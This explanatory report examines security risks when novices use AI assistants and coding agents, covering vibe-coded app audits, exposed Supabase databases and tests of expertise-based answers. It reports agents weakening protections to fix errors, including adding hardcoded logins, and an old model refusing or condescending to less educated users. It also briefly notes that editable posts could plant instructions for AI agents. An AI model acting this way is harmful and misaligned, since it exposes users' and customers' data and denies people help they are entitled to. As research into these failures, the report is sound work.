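| Both together | 400 | 240 (60%) | 37% | 88 |

The harm rate is 8.8%. Averaging the two reachability figures would give 50% instead of 37%, and a harm rate of 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 12%, which would overstate the number of exposed servers by about a third.

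Uptake has a slightly different meaning when the advice leaves out a protection. If the assistant never mentions the default password, uptake is the share of people who follow the instructions and don't change the password on their own. That share could be high among novices, because there is no suspicious instruction for them to question.

To find out whether an assistant makes novices less secure, researchers also need the harm rate among similar people who don't use an assistant, counting everyone who attempted the setup.

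No study has measured all three factors for the same setup question. The 53% from the chatbot experiment is a poor estimate of uptake because participants were told to act on the advice and had no other source of information. A better estimate would come from giving novices an ordinary assistant and web access, letting them set up something they want to keep, and checking the settings a few weeks later.

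## Exposed systems built with AI help

Researchers can also check whether strangers can get into systems that are already online. This lets them count exposed systems directly instead of estimating each factor in the harm rate. The drawback is that the AI conversation behind each system is usually private.

Most of this evidence concerns web apps made by "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in ordinary language and an agent writes nearly all of it. Like the failed upload, many of these apps depend on settings that control who can read or change stored data.

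### An audit of 200 public apps

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for projects with traces of two popular tools. Claude Code leaves a settings folder behind, and Lovable, a website for building apps by chatting, is listed as the author in the page's code. They found 74,800 projects and kept 38,078 after dropping tutorials, poorly documented projects, and very small or very large ones.

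Coding agents usually sign the changes they save. Deng and colleagues counted a project as AI-built if an agent had made the first change and agents had written at least 90% of both the changes and the lines. This left 9,041 projects, including 984 web apps with a working public address, of which the team audited a random 200. A project by a professional who lets Claude Code save every change would also meet these criteria, so the 200 apps can't be treated as a sample of novices' work.

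Two AI agents, each with two sets of auditing instructions, examined every app and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that people had introduced left 2,125. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed these separately and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable (kappa 0.87). These checks make the results much stronger evidence than a list of scanner findings. Two outside experts inspected 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found nothing the audit had missed.

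The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%), and rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high severity. Having one flaw is not necessarily serious, since the count includes faults such as missing security logs, which do not let anyone in. More worryingly, 64% of the apps had broken access control, which let people see or do things they should not. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information this way.

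The number of flaws that came from configuration depends on the definition. The researchers classed 108 (9%) as security misconfiguration and located 135 (11%) in configuration files, but only 20 were both. Of the 339 access-control flaws, 261 were in server code and one was in a configuration file, so a scanner that reads only configuration files would miss nearly all the access-control flaws.

The study has no comparison group of apps built by people. It lists OWASP's figures next to its own, and OWASP reports broken access control in only 3.7% of applications. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly because their scope and methods differ. Four AI audits followed by manual review will probably find more flaws than routine testing does.

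### Moltbook's open database

Many AI-built apps store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. On a traditional website, the site's server fetches the data and controls what each visitor may see. With Supabase, the visitor's browser can query the database directly, using a key in the page's code. This key is designed to be public, and anyone can find it.

The protection comes from row-level security, a set of rules attached to each database table that determine who may read or change each row. In a table of private messages, for example, a rule might allow only the sender and the recipient to read a message. Two users who send the same request will then each get only their own messages. If nobody has switched the rules on, the request can return everyone's messages.

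Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went online without these rules. Its founder had said on X that AI wrote all of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz describes how its researchers found the key within minutes while browsing the site like ordinary visitors. They queried the database for a few agents' names and access keys, and it returned them. The database exposed 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services.

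Any visitor could also edit any post, and because AI agents read the posts, an attacker could have planted instructions for them. Moltbook closed the gaps in four rounds of repairs, within about three hours of Wiz's first message on January 31, 2026. The first round stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables, but Wiz could still change the title of a live post, so an owner who checked only that the reported leak was gone would have stopped too early.

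Wiz sells cloud security and its page advertises the product, but the finding is solid because another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered the same fault independently. Wiz also blames AI tools for not yet accounting for access controls on the user's behalf. That may be right, but Wiz does not report what the founder asked for or what the assistant replied.

### How many apps leak

Red Access, an Israeli security firm, tried to measure how common such exposure is among apps made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets". AI Directory reports that the researchers located exposed apps with simple Google and Bing searches, which worked because the platforms often host apps on their own domains.

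Published accounts disagree about what Red Access found. The Hacker News (2026) ran an article by the firm itself, while PPC Land summarises a report in *WIRED*.

| Account | What the group of about 5,000 was | How many held sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Assets containing sensitive corporate data | About 5,000 |
| Red Access' own article | Assets that looked corporate | More than 2,000 |
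| *WIRED*, as summarised by PPC Land | Apps with essentially no access controls | Close to 2,000 |

The sensitive share of the 380,000 is 1.3% by the first account and about 0.5% by the other two. The 40% figure that has also circulated is the sensitive share of the 5,000. None of these figures is the share of AI-built apps that leak, because the 380,000 excludes private apps and search engines do not list every public one.

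Axios opened several of the apps and confirmed that they were exposed, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. According to AI Directory, *WIRED* also looked at some but could not confirm that the data was as real or sensitive as it appeared. Base44 told Axios that the owners of two apps had made them public on purpose. Red Access also listed a couple's holiday plans among its examples, which people may share deliberately. Like Wiz, Red Access has a commercial interest in the problem, and its article ends by offering a free audit.

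*Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a newer survey with a clearer denominator, by Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, and the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. They found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 (71%) sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in. Many of these exposures are presumably harmless, since an online shop, for example, has to show its products to everyone. In 7,403 projects (21% of those examined), the records included email addresses. Some will be contact addresses meant for the public, but one forum exposed more than 80,000 user profiles.

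### Assistant, platform or user

An exposed database table looks the same from outside whether the assistant omitted the access rules, the platform left them off or the user ignored a warning. All three may have happened at Moltbook. In a review of its 2025 security changes, Supabase (2026) explains that row-level security is on by default for tables created in its dashboard, but tables created with outside tools can lack it unless the owner turns on a separate setting. A novice who uses the dashboard therefore gets a secure default that an agent creating the same table with commands may not get. Supabase also emails owners about unprotected tables, so Moltbook's founder may have received a warning.

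The companies involved disagree about who is responsible. A public vulnerability record, reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes how insufficient row-level access rules let strangers read or change data in sites built with Lovable. The record also notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Red Access told Axios that some platforms made apps public by default. Replit replied that users can change the setting with a single click.

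A platform can expose users even when they follow all its instructions. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined apps on sites for sharing AI models and flagged 936 that followed the official instructions for storing passwords and keys but potentially leaked them through logs anyone could read. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many leaks. These apps use AI models but were not necessarily built by one.

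Deng and colleagues tried to identify the cause of each of the 1,186 flaws they studied from the code, its comments and its change history. They then chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had a newer agent, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, build the same feature three times from a short, non-expert request.

| Cause, as the researchers judged it | Flaws | Repeat attempts in which the flaw returned |
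|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated a necessary security rule | 658 (55.5%) | 16 of 66 |
| The design took shortcuts suitable for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | 13 of 42 |
| The agent added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 (9.3%) | 4 of 30 |
| The agent fixed an error by weakening a protection | 100 (8.4%) | 13 of 27 |
| The app relied on the user to take a security step | 72 (6.1%) | 1 of 12 |
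| The agent left a temporary gap and never closed it | 50 (4.2%) | 6 of 21 |
| The agent relied on a technical feature that did not exist | 13 (1.1%) | Not tested |
| The instructions asked for something insecure | 9 (0.8%) | 1 of 12 |

The fourth row is the real-world counterpart of the certificate and permission errors. In one project, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code. The fifth row includes an app that saved copies of its database as files. Keeping them private was up to the user, who published them on GitHub.

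These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers generally did not have the original conversations. They point out that they could recognise an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments, so their count of nine is probably too low. A user may also have asked for a protection that the agent left out, and the files might not show the request.

The repeat attempts are better evidence about the agent, because the researchers controlled the request. The flaw returned in 54 of 210 attempts (26%), so an agent can produce such flaws without being asked for anything insecure. Its absence from the other 74% does not show that the original users caused it, since the model was different and agents vary from one attempt to the next. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate to 11%. A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to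 46%, whereas Wang and colleagues had found fewer flaws with expert-style prompts. Deng and colleagues suggest that their agent followed the detailed instructions literally and used less of its own judgement.

Three kinds of evidence would help separate the causes in real cases:

| Evidence | What it would reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Whether the assistant chose the open setting, warned about it or left a step to the user | Most are private, and people who share theirs may be unusual |
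| The platform's defaults on the day the app was built | Whether the data was open before anyone changed a setting | Defaults change, and can differ between the dashboard and outside tools |
| Apps built by similar novices without AI | Whether they would have exposed their data anyway | Many would never finish an app |

Even with complete records, researchers may not be able to attribute an exposure to a single cause. The assistant could have protected Moltbook by writing the rules, the platform by keeping new tables closed, or the user by acting on the warning email. If researchers attribute to each of them every exposure it could have prevented, the shares can add up to more than 100%.

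### Platforms that changed a default

When a platform changes a default, researchers can compare apps created shortly before and after the change. The assistants and users should be similar in both groups, so a sudden difference would probably come from the default.

Not every change of this kind is useful. In a statement reposted by TraeAI, Lovable says it made new projects private by default on all plans in December 2025. But that setting controlled who could see a project's code and chat, so a private project could still have a published app with an open database. The change also went partly wrong when Lovable accidentally reopened the chats of public projects in February 2026, according to The Stack. Hercules, another app builder, announced a similar switch in *Apps Are Private by Default*, but applied it to existing apps as well, which left no unchanged group for comparison.

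In a more promising change, Supabase (2026) announced in April 2026 that new tables would stay closed until someone explicitly granted access, explaining that agents now create many tables without human review. Under the old defaults, anyone with the public key could reach every new table in the standard part of the database, and only row-level rules limited what they could read or change. The new default was to apply to new projects from May 30 and existing projects on October 30, though existing tables would stay reachable. A note on a June change to Supabase's command-line tool, reproduced by Coveralls (2026), refers to the closed setting as "the new cloud default".

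No one seems to have published a before-and-after comparison yet. Crissy Field's data covers the right months, from December 2025 to September 2026, but researchers would need to know when each project was created, not just when the archive saved it. An earlier scan can't replace the "before" group. A social media post on Intruder's page says that a researcher found readable databases in 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps in 2025, or 10%. The difference between that figure and Crissy Field's 21% doesn't show that exposure doubled, because the two surveys counted different things.

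The comparison would also need care with dates, because Supabase introduced the default gradually over several weeks and cautious users could choose it from April 28. New AI models came out during the same period. Researchers could account for their effect by tracking apps on another database service that kept its defaults.

The result would also depend on how agents respond to the new error. When an app tries to read a closed table, Supabase refuses and returns a hint with the exact command that grants access. In Supabase's example, the command lets visitors who have not logged in read the table. Supabase instructs users to turn on row-level security and write the rules at the same time, but the error disappears even if the agent runs only the command in the hint. If exposure hardly fell after May 30, one likely reason would be that agents were running only that command.

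## Whether answers change with the user's apparent expertise

An assistant might answer the owner of the photo server differently from a professional administrator, even if both want the same thing. It can only tell them apart by expertise cues, meaning anything in the conversation that suggests how much the user knows, such as "I'm new to this" or a casual mention of a "reverse proxy". Comparing the answers that real novices and administrators get would not isolate the effect of these cues, because the two groups also ask about different things.

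### The same task sent twice

In a paired test, researchers send each task to the assistant in two separate conversations and change only the cue about the user's expertise. One version of the photo question might open with "I've never set up a server before" and the other with "I've run Linux servers for ten years". Graders judge the setting, the warning and the explanation separately, since an assistant could recommend the same open port to both users but explain the danger to only one.

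Suppose the grades for the setting in 200 different tasks come out like this:

| | Expert version insecure | Expert version not insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice version insecure | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Novice version not insecure | 10 | 126 | 136 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The insecure rate is 64 ÷ 200 = 32% for the novice version and 50 ÷ 200 = 25% for the expert version. Only the 34 pairs with different grades say anything about the cue. If the cue had no effect, about 17 of them should go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

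(24 − 10)² ÷ (24 + 10) = 196 ÷ 34 = 5.76

The p-value is about 0.016, so a split at least this uneven would be rare if the cue made no difference. If the same two rates had come from two unrelated sets of 200 questions, p would be about 0.12. Pairing is more sensitive because some tasks draw insecure answers whoever asks, and those tasks affect both versions equally. The assistant's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but this should push about as many pairs one way as the other. Sending 20 tasks ten times each would not produce 200 independent pairs.

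The invented result is still fragile. The 95% interval for the seven-point gap runs from about 1 to 13 points. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious version of the test, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. That would give a test statistic of 4.97 and a p-value of about 0.026. Researchers who test three outcomes also need a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.0167. The result just meets this threshold with the first formula but not with the more cautious one.

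Warnings are harder to compare. An answer that recommends a VPN has less to warn about than one that recommends opening a port, so warnings are comparable only in the 40 pairs where both answers are insecure. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the danger in the question, as in the tests of unprompted warnings. Both versions of the question then call for the same warning, so researchers can compare all 200 pairs.

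### Identity, vocabulary and question quality

Real novices differ from real experts in several ways at once. They may say they are beginners, use everyday words and leave out facts that the assistant needs. A test that changes all three together cannot show which one matters. Each of these pairs changes only one:

| What changes | Novice version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "I'm a beginner. How do I see my photo server on my phone when I'm out?" | "I'm a system administrator. How do I see my photo server on my phone when I'm out?" |
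| Vocabulary | "How do I see my photo server on my phone when I'm out?" | "How do I give my phone remote access to my photo server?" |
| Question quality | "My photos don't load when I'm out." | "My photos load at home but not when I'm out. Only two phones need them." |

Combining the three changes in every possible way gives eight versions of each task. Comparing them would also show whether the changes reinforce each other. Researchers have to keep requests for security out of all eight versions. An administrator may be more likely to make such a request, and in Firouzi and colleagues' study, asking for security raised the share of secure scripts from GPT-4o.

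Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues report conflicting results on prompt style. Their prompts also differed in how much information they contained, so the results do not show what an assistant does when it has reason to think the user is a beginner.

Cues for the same trait can also give conflicting results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared outcomes for Black and White users, signalling race through names, dialect, explicit labels or earlier conversation. In six of nine comparisons, the results for dialect departed from the direction that most cues agreed on, and the results for earlier conversation did so in five. Expertise cues may be just as inconsistent, so a result for users who say they are beginners may not hold for users who only write like beginners.

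### Junior and senior developers

No published study seems to have run a paired test of whether setup advice changes with the user's apparent expertise, so direct evidence is missing.

Gupta and colleagues came closest in method. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, 1,055 programming puzzles in 19 versions. One version did not describe the user. The other 18 described the user as a developer of a given nationality, gender and experience level (one year for juniors, seven for seniors). Each junior had a senior counterpart of the same nationality and gender.

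The user's stated experience made little difference to whether the programs worked. When the paper's figures are averaged, Gemini solved 65.4% of the puzzles for juniors, 66.5% for seniors and 67.6% when the prompt did not describe the user. GPT-OSS solved 40.9% for juniors, 41.5% for seniors and only 36.7% without a description. That last comparison is doubtful because the researchers discarded answers that hit the length limit, and these seem to count as failures. They discarded 275 answers from the version without a description and about 200 for each persona.

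A security scanner also found no pattern by persona. It flagged 40 problems in about 20,000 Gemini programs, all of low severity, and 916 in 16,117 GPT-OSS programs, nearly all of low severity. These results provide almost no evidence about setup advice, because contest puzzles barely involve security. They have no ports to open or passwords to change, so an assistant has few chances to treat a junior's security differently.

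The models did refer to the user's experience, however. Gemini did so in 53% of cases, in its reasoning, its answer or both. GPT-OSS did so in 31% of its reasoning but only 0.1% of its answers. Even when answers do not mention the user's background, researchers therefore have to compare the answers given to different personas before ruling out an effect. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of describing the user and chose the one that produced the most references to the persona, so the models might refer less often to a passing remark in an ordinary conversation.

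#### Users who asked for vulnerable code

Bosnak, Moslemi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Vulnerability Generation with LLMs*, also varied the user's job, but their imaginary users asked for insecure code. The main prompts told three small open models to write a C program that "deliberately contains" a named type of flaw or fits a description of one. The researchers then took the programs that had any detectable flaw and counted how many had the requested type:

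| User's stated role | Qwen2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 73.8% | 61.1% | 77.3% |
| Software engineer | 77.5% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| DevOps engineer (runs servers and deployments) | 77.4% | 60.1% | 83.6% |
| Penetration tester | 71.6% | 62.1% | 76.3% |
| Security researcher | 73.5% | 55.1% | 79.3% |

According to the abstract, professional roles "consistently" had higher success rates than students. The table does not support this, since students did better in six of the 12 comparisons with a professional role. In a second set of prompts, which another model wrote from existing vulnerable programs, students did better in only two of 12. Gemma was the only model for which the same role, DevOps engineer, had the highest success rate in both sets.

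A higher figure here means the model followed the order more precisely. It does not show that a professional who wants a safe server gets worse advice than a student. The main prompts also banned warnings and explanations, two of the three things a paired test of setup advice would grade. Little in this study applies to novices apart from the idea of varying the user's role.

### Quiz questions with a biography

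An older experiment found larger differences between users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice. Each question followed a short user biography, except in a control version with no biography.

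On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than in the control. On the science questions, Claude again did worse for the less educated users, while GPT-4 showed no significant drop. The largest drop overall was for users who had both little education and limited English.

These biographies differed in much more than education. The educated native speaker was a Harvard neuroscientist who played the violin. The less educated one, Jimmy from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and liked to fish, hunt and whittle. Jimmy's dialect, hobbies and rural home could each have affected the answers.

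The researchers therefore ran a second comparison with matched biographies that differed only in education, once for an American and once for an Iranian:

| Correct answers | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
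| Claude, science | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Claude, misconceptions | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama, science | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama, misconceptions | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |

GPT-4 showed no significant effect in this comparison. Claude did worse for both less educated users, and far worse for the Iranian one. Llama's results were not clearly related to education. On the science questions, every biography lowered Llama's score by more than ten percentage points, and it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. Llama is a small model, and the extra text before the question may simply have confused it.

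Some of Claude's errors were refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control. In one refusal, it called the question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

The size of these gaps probably does not carry over to setup advice today, because all three models are several generations old, the biographies were close to caricatures, and a multiple-choice answer leaves no room for a warning or a safer alternative. The refusals are more relevant. If an assistant tells a novice that the firewall is too technical, the novice still has to finish setting up the server, and graders would have to count that answer as unusable.

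### Experts who got fewer facts

Newer models show a gap in the opposite direction when they give advice in full sentences. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about giving up smoking. Each question followed a one-line description of one of 12 users, who ranged from a 16-year-old to a 68-year-old and from novice to expert. They ran each combination five times with an added instruction to give everyone the same core facts and five times without it, producing 2,880 answers. A program checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms. The main counts leave out a question about pregnancy because the medical advice differs.

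Without the added instruction, five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with an average of 4.17 facts for novices and 2.74 for experts. The gap was 0.99 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about half a fact for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more facts than novices, with averages of 4.92 and 4.72. The added instruction narrowed the gap in three of the other five models.

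Novices had a different disadvantage in that all six models were more likely to refer them to a doctor or another authority than they were to refer experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of answers to novices and 26% of answers to experts, and Claude Haiku did so in 61% and 9%.

Yousefi and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute these differences to expertise alone, because the users' occupations and smoking histories also varied. The 40-year-old novice was an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years. The 40-year-old expert was a lung specialist who had smoked in secret for years and claimed to know the clinical literature. Claude Sonnet's answer to the specialist focused on shame and contained only two of the seven facts. The model may have been responding to the secrecy, or to the claim that the user already knew the research. The study also included only four experts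 and four novices, and repeating the questions did not increase that number.

The program could detect that an answer named a drug, but not whether the answer recommended it or advised against it. Nobody checked the program's fact counts against counts made by human readers.

Even so, the omissions plausibly carry over to setup advice. If a model leaves out basic facts because the user claims to know them, it could do the same outside medicine. Administrators are expected to know that they should replace default passwords, so an assistant might not remind a user who mentions ten years of experience. Some designs encourage such omissions. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes experts as wanting dense answers that "omit all foundational scaffolding", and a security warning could easily count as scaffolding.

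A setting is harder to leave out than a warning or an explanation. A command that changes a folder's permissions has to contain a mode such as 755 or 777, whoever asks. Apparent expertise may therefore affect warnings and explanations more than settings, which is another reason to grade the three separately. The referrals are less likely to carry over in the same form, because someone with a home server has no obvious equivalent of a doctor.

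### Guessing expertise from a question

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model who the user was. Most people who ask about a broken upload do not describe their background, so an assistant that adapts to expertise has to infer it.

Average differences between experts' and other users' questions are of little help in judging a user's expertise from a single question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, analysed 1,198 questions to a company's assistant from users whom the company had labelled intermediate or expert. Experts wrote longer sentences and used more of the product's technical terms, and both differences were statistically significant. But experts averaged only 0.19 such terms per question, so at least four in five of their questions contained none. A language model that rated the questions from 0 (novice) to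 2 (expert) gave experts' questions an average of 0.53 and intermediate users' questions 0.43, both nearer to novice than to the users' labelled level.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) added information about how people typed. Forty students sent a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The system recorded pauses between keys, typing speed and corrections. GPT-4.1 estimated each rating from the text and the typing data, given ten earlier questions from the same student with their ratings.

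| Method | Average error on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.600 |
| Best earlier method | 1.162 |
| Always guessing "novice" | about 0.95 |
| Typing data only | 0.790 |
| Text only | 0.488 |
| Text and typing data | 0.398 |

The third row is not in the paper but follows from its counts, since students rated themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions. A program that always guessed "novice" would have beaten the best earlier method, so the reported 65.7% reduction in error makes the new system look better than it is. The new system's average error of 0.398 is still clearly lower than that program's.

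Judging a user's expertise from text alone or typing alone can give the wrong result. One student, an expert in computer science, wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". The text-only method classed this student as a novice because the request was broad. The typing-only method classed a beginner in chemistry as proficient because the student typed fluently. The method that combined text and typing classed both students correctly.

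Its accuracy depends heavily on the ten rated examples. In the chemistry case, the model's stated reasoning began with the student's earlier ratings, so it was partly predicting that a beginner would remain a beginner. The error was higher when the examples came from other students. At the start of a conversation, an assistant also lacks rated examples from the user, unless it has a record of the user's past conversations and can tell how expert the user was in each.

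The ratings also measure what students thought they knew. A data scientist who overestimates their knowledge of cloud permissions would count as an expert, and a system that classified them as one would score as correct. Average error does not distinguish between mistaking a novice for an expert and the reverse, although the two mistakes may have different consequences.

Setup questions add a difficulty that was largely absent from Park and colleagues' tasks. People with a broken server often paste an error message, a command or part of a configuration file. The pasted text is full of technical terms that the user may not understand, and pasting leaves almost no typing to analyse.

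## Whether assistants should adjust to expertise

Assistants should not necessarily give novices and experts different answers, even if they could reliably tell them apart. An assistant could adjust the setting it recommends, the explanation, the warning, and its willingness to provide a risky command on request. The arguments differ for each. For example, a novice can ask for more detail if an explanation is too short, but may never find out that a setting is too permissive.

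### One request and three policies

Suppose the owner of a small booking website keeps its app on one rented server and its database on another. The app cannot connect, so the owner asks, "How do I allow remote connections to my database?" The database uses PostgreSQL, which by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The owner has to make PostgreSQL accept connections from the network, add the app's account to its access list, and open port 5432 in the firewall.

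The access list and the firewall rule each specify which addresses can connect. If the owner enters only the app server's address in both, no other machine can reach the login. If the owner enters 0.0.0.0/0, which means any address, the app can still connect, but anyone else can also reach the login and try to guess passwords.

Under a uniform policy, the assistant tells everyone to allow access only from the app's address, so it never has to guess a user's expertise. An administrator who needs wider access can add it in seconds, but a novice who starts with wider access does not know to narrow it. The policy is also easy to test because graders can write down the right setting for each task in advance.

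Under an expertise policy, the assistant first judges how much the user knows. It gives a novice every step, the narrow address and the reason for it. It gives an apparent expert a ready-made command, perhaps with 0.0.0.0/0 in it, because it assumes the expert will narrow the address or has another firewall in front of the server. The policy is attractive because both users get an answer they can use immediately.

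Under a situation policy, the assistant asks whether strangers can reach the machine and what data it holds, because the danger depends on these facts much more than on the user's knowledge. An open database of made-up test records on an isolated laptop harms nobody, and an administrator's open customer database is as exposed as a novice's.

| Part of the answer | Uniform policy | Expertise policy | Situation policy |
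|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | App's address only | Novice: app's address only. Expert: any address, for the expert to narrow | Public server: app's address only. Isolated test machine: any address |
| Explanation | The same steps for everyone | Novice: all steps, with reasons. Expert: the command | Steps for the machine described |
| Warning | One sentence for everyone | Novices only | Only if strangers could reach the machine or it holds other people's data |
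| Reply to "just open it to everyone" | Offers the narrow setting instead | Expert: the command. Novice: the narrow setting | Isolated machine: the command. Public server: the danger first, then the user's choice |

These are the pure versions, and a provider can mix them, for example by recommending the same setting to everyone but varying the explanation.

### What tailoring gains

Someone who has never edited PostgreSQL's access list needs to know where the file is, what each part of a line means, and that the program may need a restart before a change takes effect. An administrator who needs only one line has to scroll past all of this to find it. People who keep getting advice they don't need may also stop reading it, including the warnings.

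Some evidence suggests that users like tailored explanations. In the study by Park and colleagues, students rated two answers to each question, an ordinary one and one whose detail, terminology and conceptual complexity were tailored to the level of expertise they had just reported. Average satisfaction was 4.36 out of 5 for the tailored answers and 3.71 for the ordinary ones.

The students reported their own level, so the result measures the benefit of tailoring without any errors from an assistant guessing that level. It also applies mainly to beginners, since students rated themselves in the lowest two of five levels for 896 of the 1,270 questions (71%) and as experts for only 45. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety because a student might well prefer a simple answer that leaves out a danger.

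### The cost of misjudging someone

Park and colleagues say a question can mislead an assistant about the user's expertise, because experts may simplify their questions to save time and novices may use technical terms they do not fully understand. In an invented example, 700 novices and 300 experts ask about remote connections, and the assistant misjudges 20% of each group. It then gives the expert answer to 140 novices and the novice answer to 60 experts. Of the 380 people it treats as experts, only 240 (63%) are experts.

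Suppose also that the ready-made command saves each expert one minute, and that one in five misjudged novices ends up with a database strangers can reach. The expertise policy would then save experts 240 minutes in total and expose 28 databases, or less than nine minutes saved per exposed database.

More generally, treating someone as an expert is worthwhile only if

p × T > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (T + L)

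where *p* is the probability that the user is an expert, *T* is the time the expert answer saves an expert, and *L* is the average loss to a novice who gets it by mistake. If an exposed database costs its owner ten hours, *L* for the open setting is 0.2 × 600 = 120 minutes. Suppose that leaving out the warning leads one misjudged novice in 100 to open the database later, and that a short explanation costs a novice one minute to ask a follow-up question:

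| What an apparent expert gets | Time saved per expert | Average loss per misjudged novice | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter explanation | 1 minute | 1 minute | 50% |
| No warning | 5 seconds | 6 minutes | 98.6% |
| A command that admits everyone | 1 minute | 120 minutes | 99.2% |

In this example, 63% of the people the assistant treats as experts really are experts. That is enough to justify a shorter explanation, but far too few to justify dropping the warning or loosening the setting. Even with a misreading rate of 1%, only 297 of 304 apparent experts (97.7%) would be real experts.

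The time losses are guesses, but large changes to them would not remove the gap between settings and explanations. A certainty of 63% would justify the open command only if the average loss to a misjudged novice fell from 120 minutes to less than two. The calculation also leaves out losses to the website's customers, which would raise the required certainty further.

Asking users about their experience can help an assistant avoid misjudging their expertise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user wishes to be better at drawing and the assistant asks whether they are a beginner. The same question would help an assistant decide how to explain PostgreSQL. The answer would be a weaker reason to recommend a less secure setting, because people can sincerely overestimate what they know.

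### Experts' mistakes, free claims and condescension

Even when an assistant correctly identifies a user as an expert, that user can still leave a database open. Professional administrators often introduce misconfigurations while fixing access errors, and most of Ryu and colleagues' security-trained participants submitted code with both planted flaws. One argument for the expertise policy is that experts notice their mistakes sooner and have colleagues or monitoring tools to catch them. This is plausible for an administrator at a large company, but less so for one setting up a club's website in their spare time. It also doesn't justify leaving out a warning, which takes only five seconds to read.

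Anyone can falsely claim to be an expert. That is a serious problem when someone seeks instructions for harming others, but a person who falsely claims to be a database administrator mostly puts their own database at risk, and anyone determined to use 0.0.0.0/0 can find it on a forum. False claims matter more when the database holds data about a website's customers, who would bear much of the risk without knowing about the claim. An assistant can reasonably give a self-described expert a shorter explanation while still recommending the same protections for customers.

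Judging people's competence can also be unfair. A guess based on spelling or dialect may be a guess about education or first language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that an old Claude model refused more questions from less educated foreign users. OpenAI tells its assistants to apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations and to ignore irrelevant details. In one of its examples, a user in traditional clothing asks for dinner recipes, and OpenAI calls it presumptuous to suggest dishes from the culture the clothes seem to indicate.

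Giving everyone the beginner's explanation does not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI also lists over-explaining as something that makes an assistant condescending. Adjusting to what users say they want is fairer. If a user asks for "just the command", the assistant can keep the explanation to one line. A user who writes poor English should get simpler sentences but the same recommended setting and warning as anyone else.

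### Asking about the machine

The case for the situation policy comes partly from problems much harder than setting up a booking website. NYU's page about AI advice gives the example of domestic abuse, where technically valid advice can be wrong for the person who receives it. An assistant needs to know who controls the device or account, and whether a change might reveal the user's intentions, provoke retaliation or destroy evidence. The researchers propose judging advice by asking, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" For the database, the answer depends on who can reach it and what it contains.

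A novice may not know whether a machine is reachable from the internet. The assistant can ask questions that a novice can answer, such as "Do you rent this server from a company, or is it a computer at home?" and "Will the database hold anyone else's names, emails or payments?" If the novice is unsure, the assistant can recommend the more restrictive setting. An agent can check some of the facts itself, such as the machine's network addresses and firewall rules.

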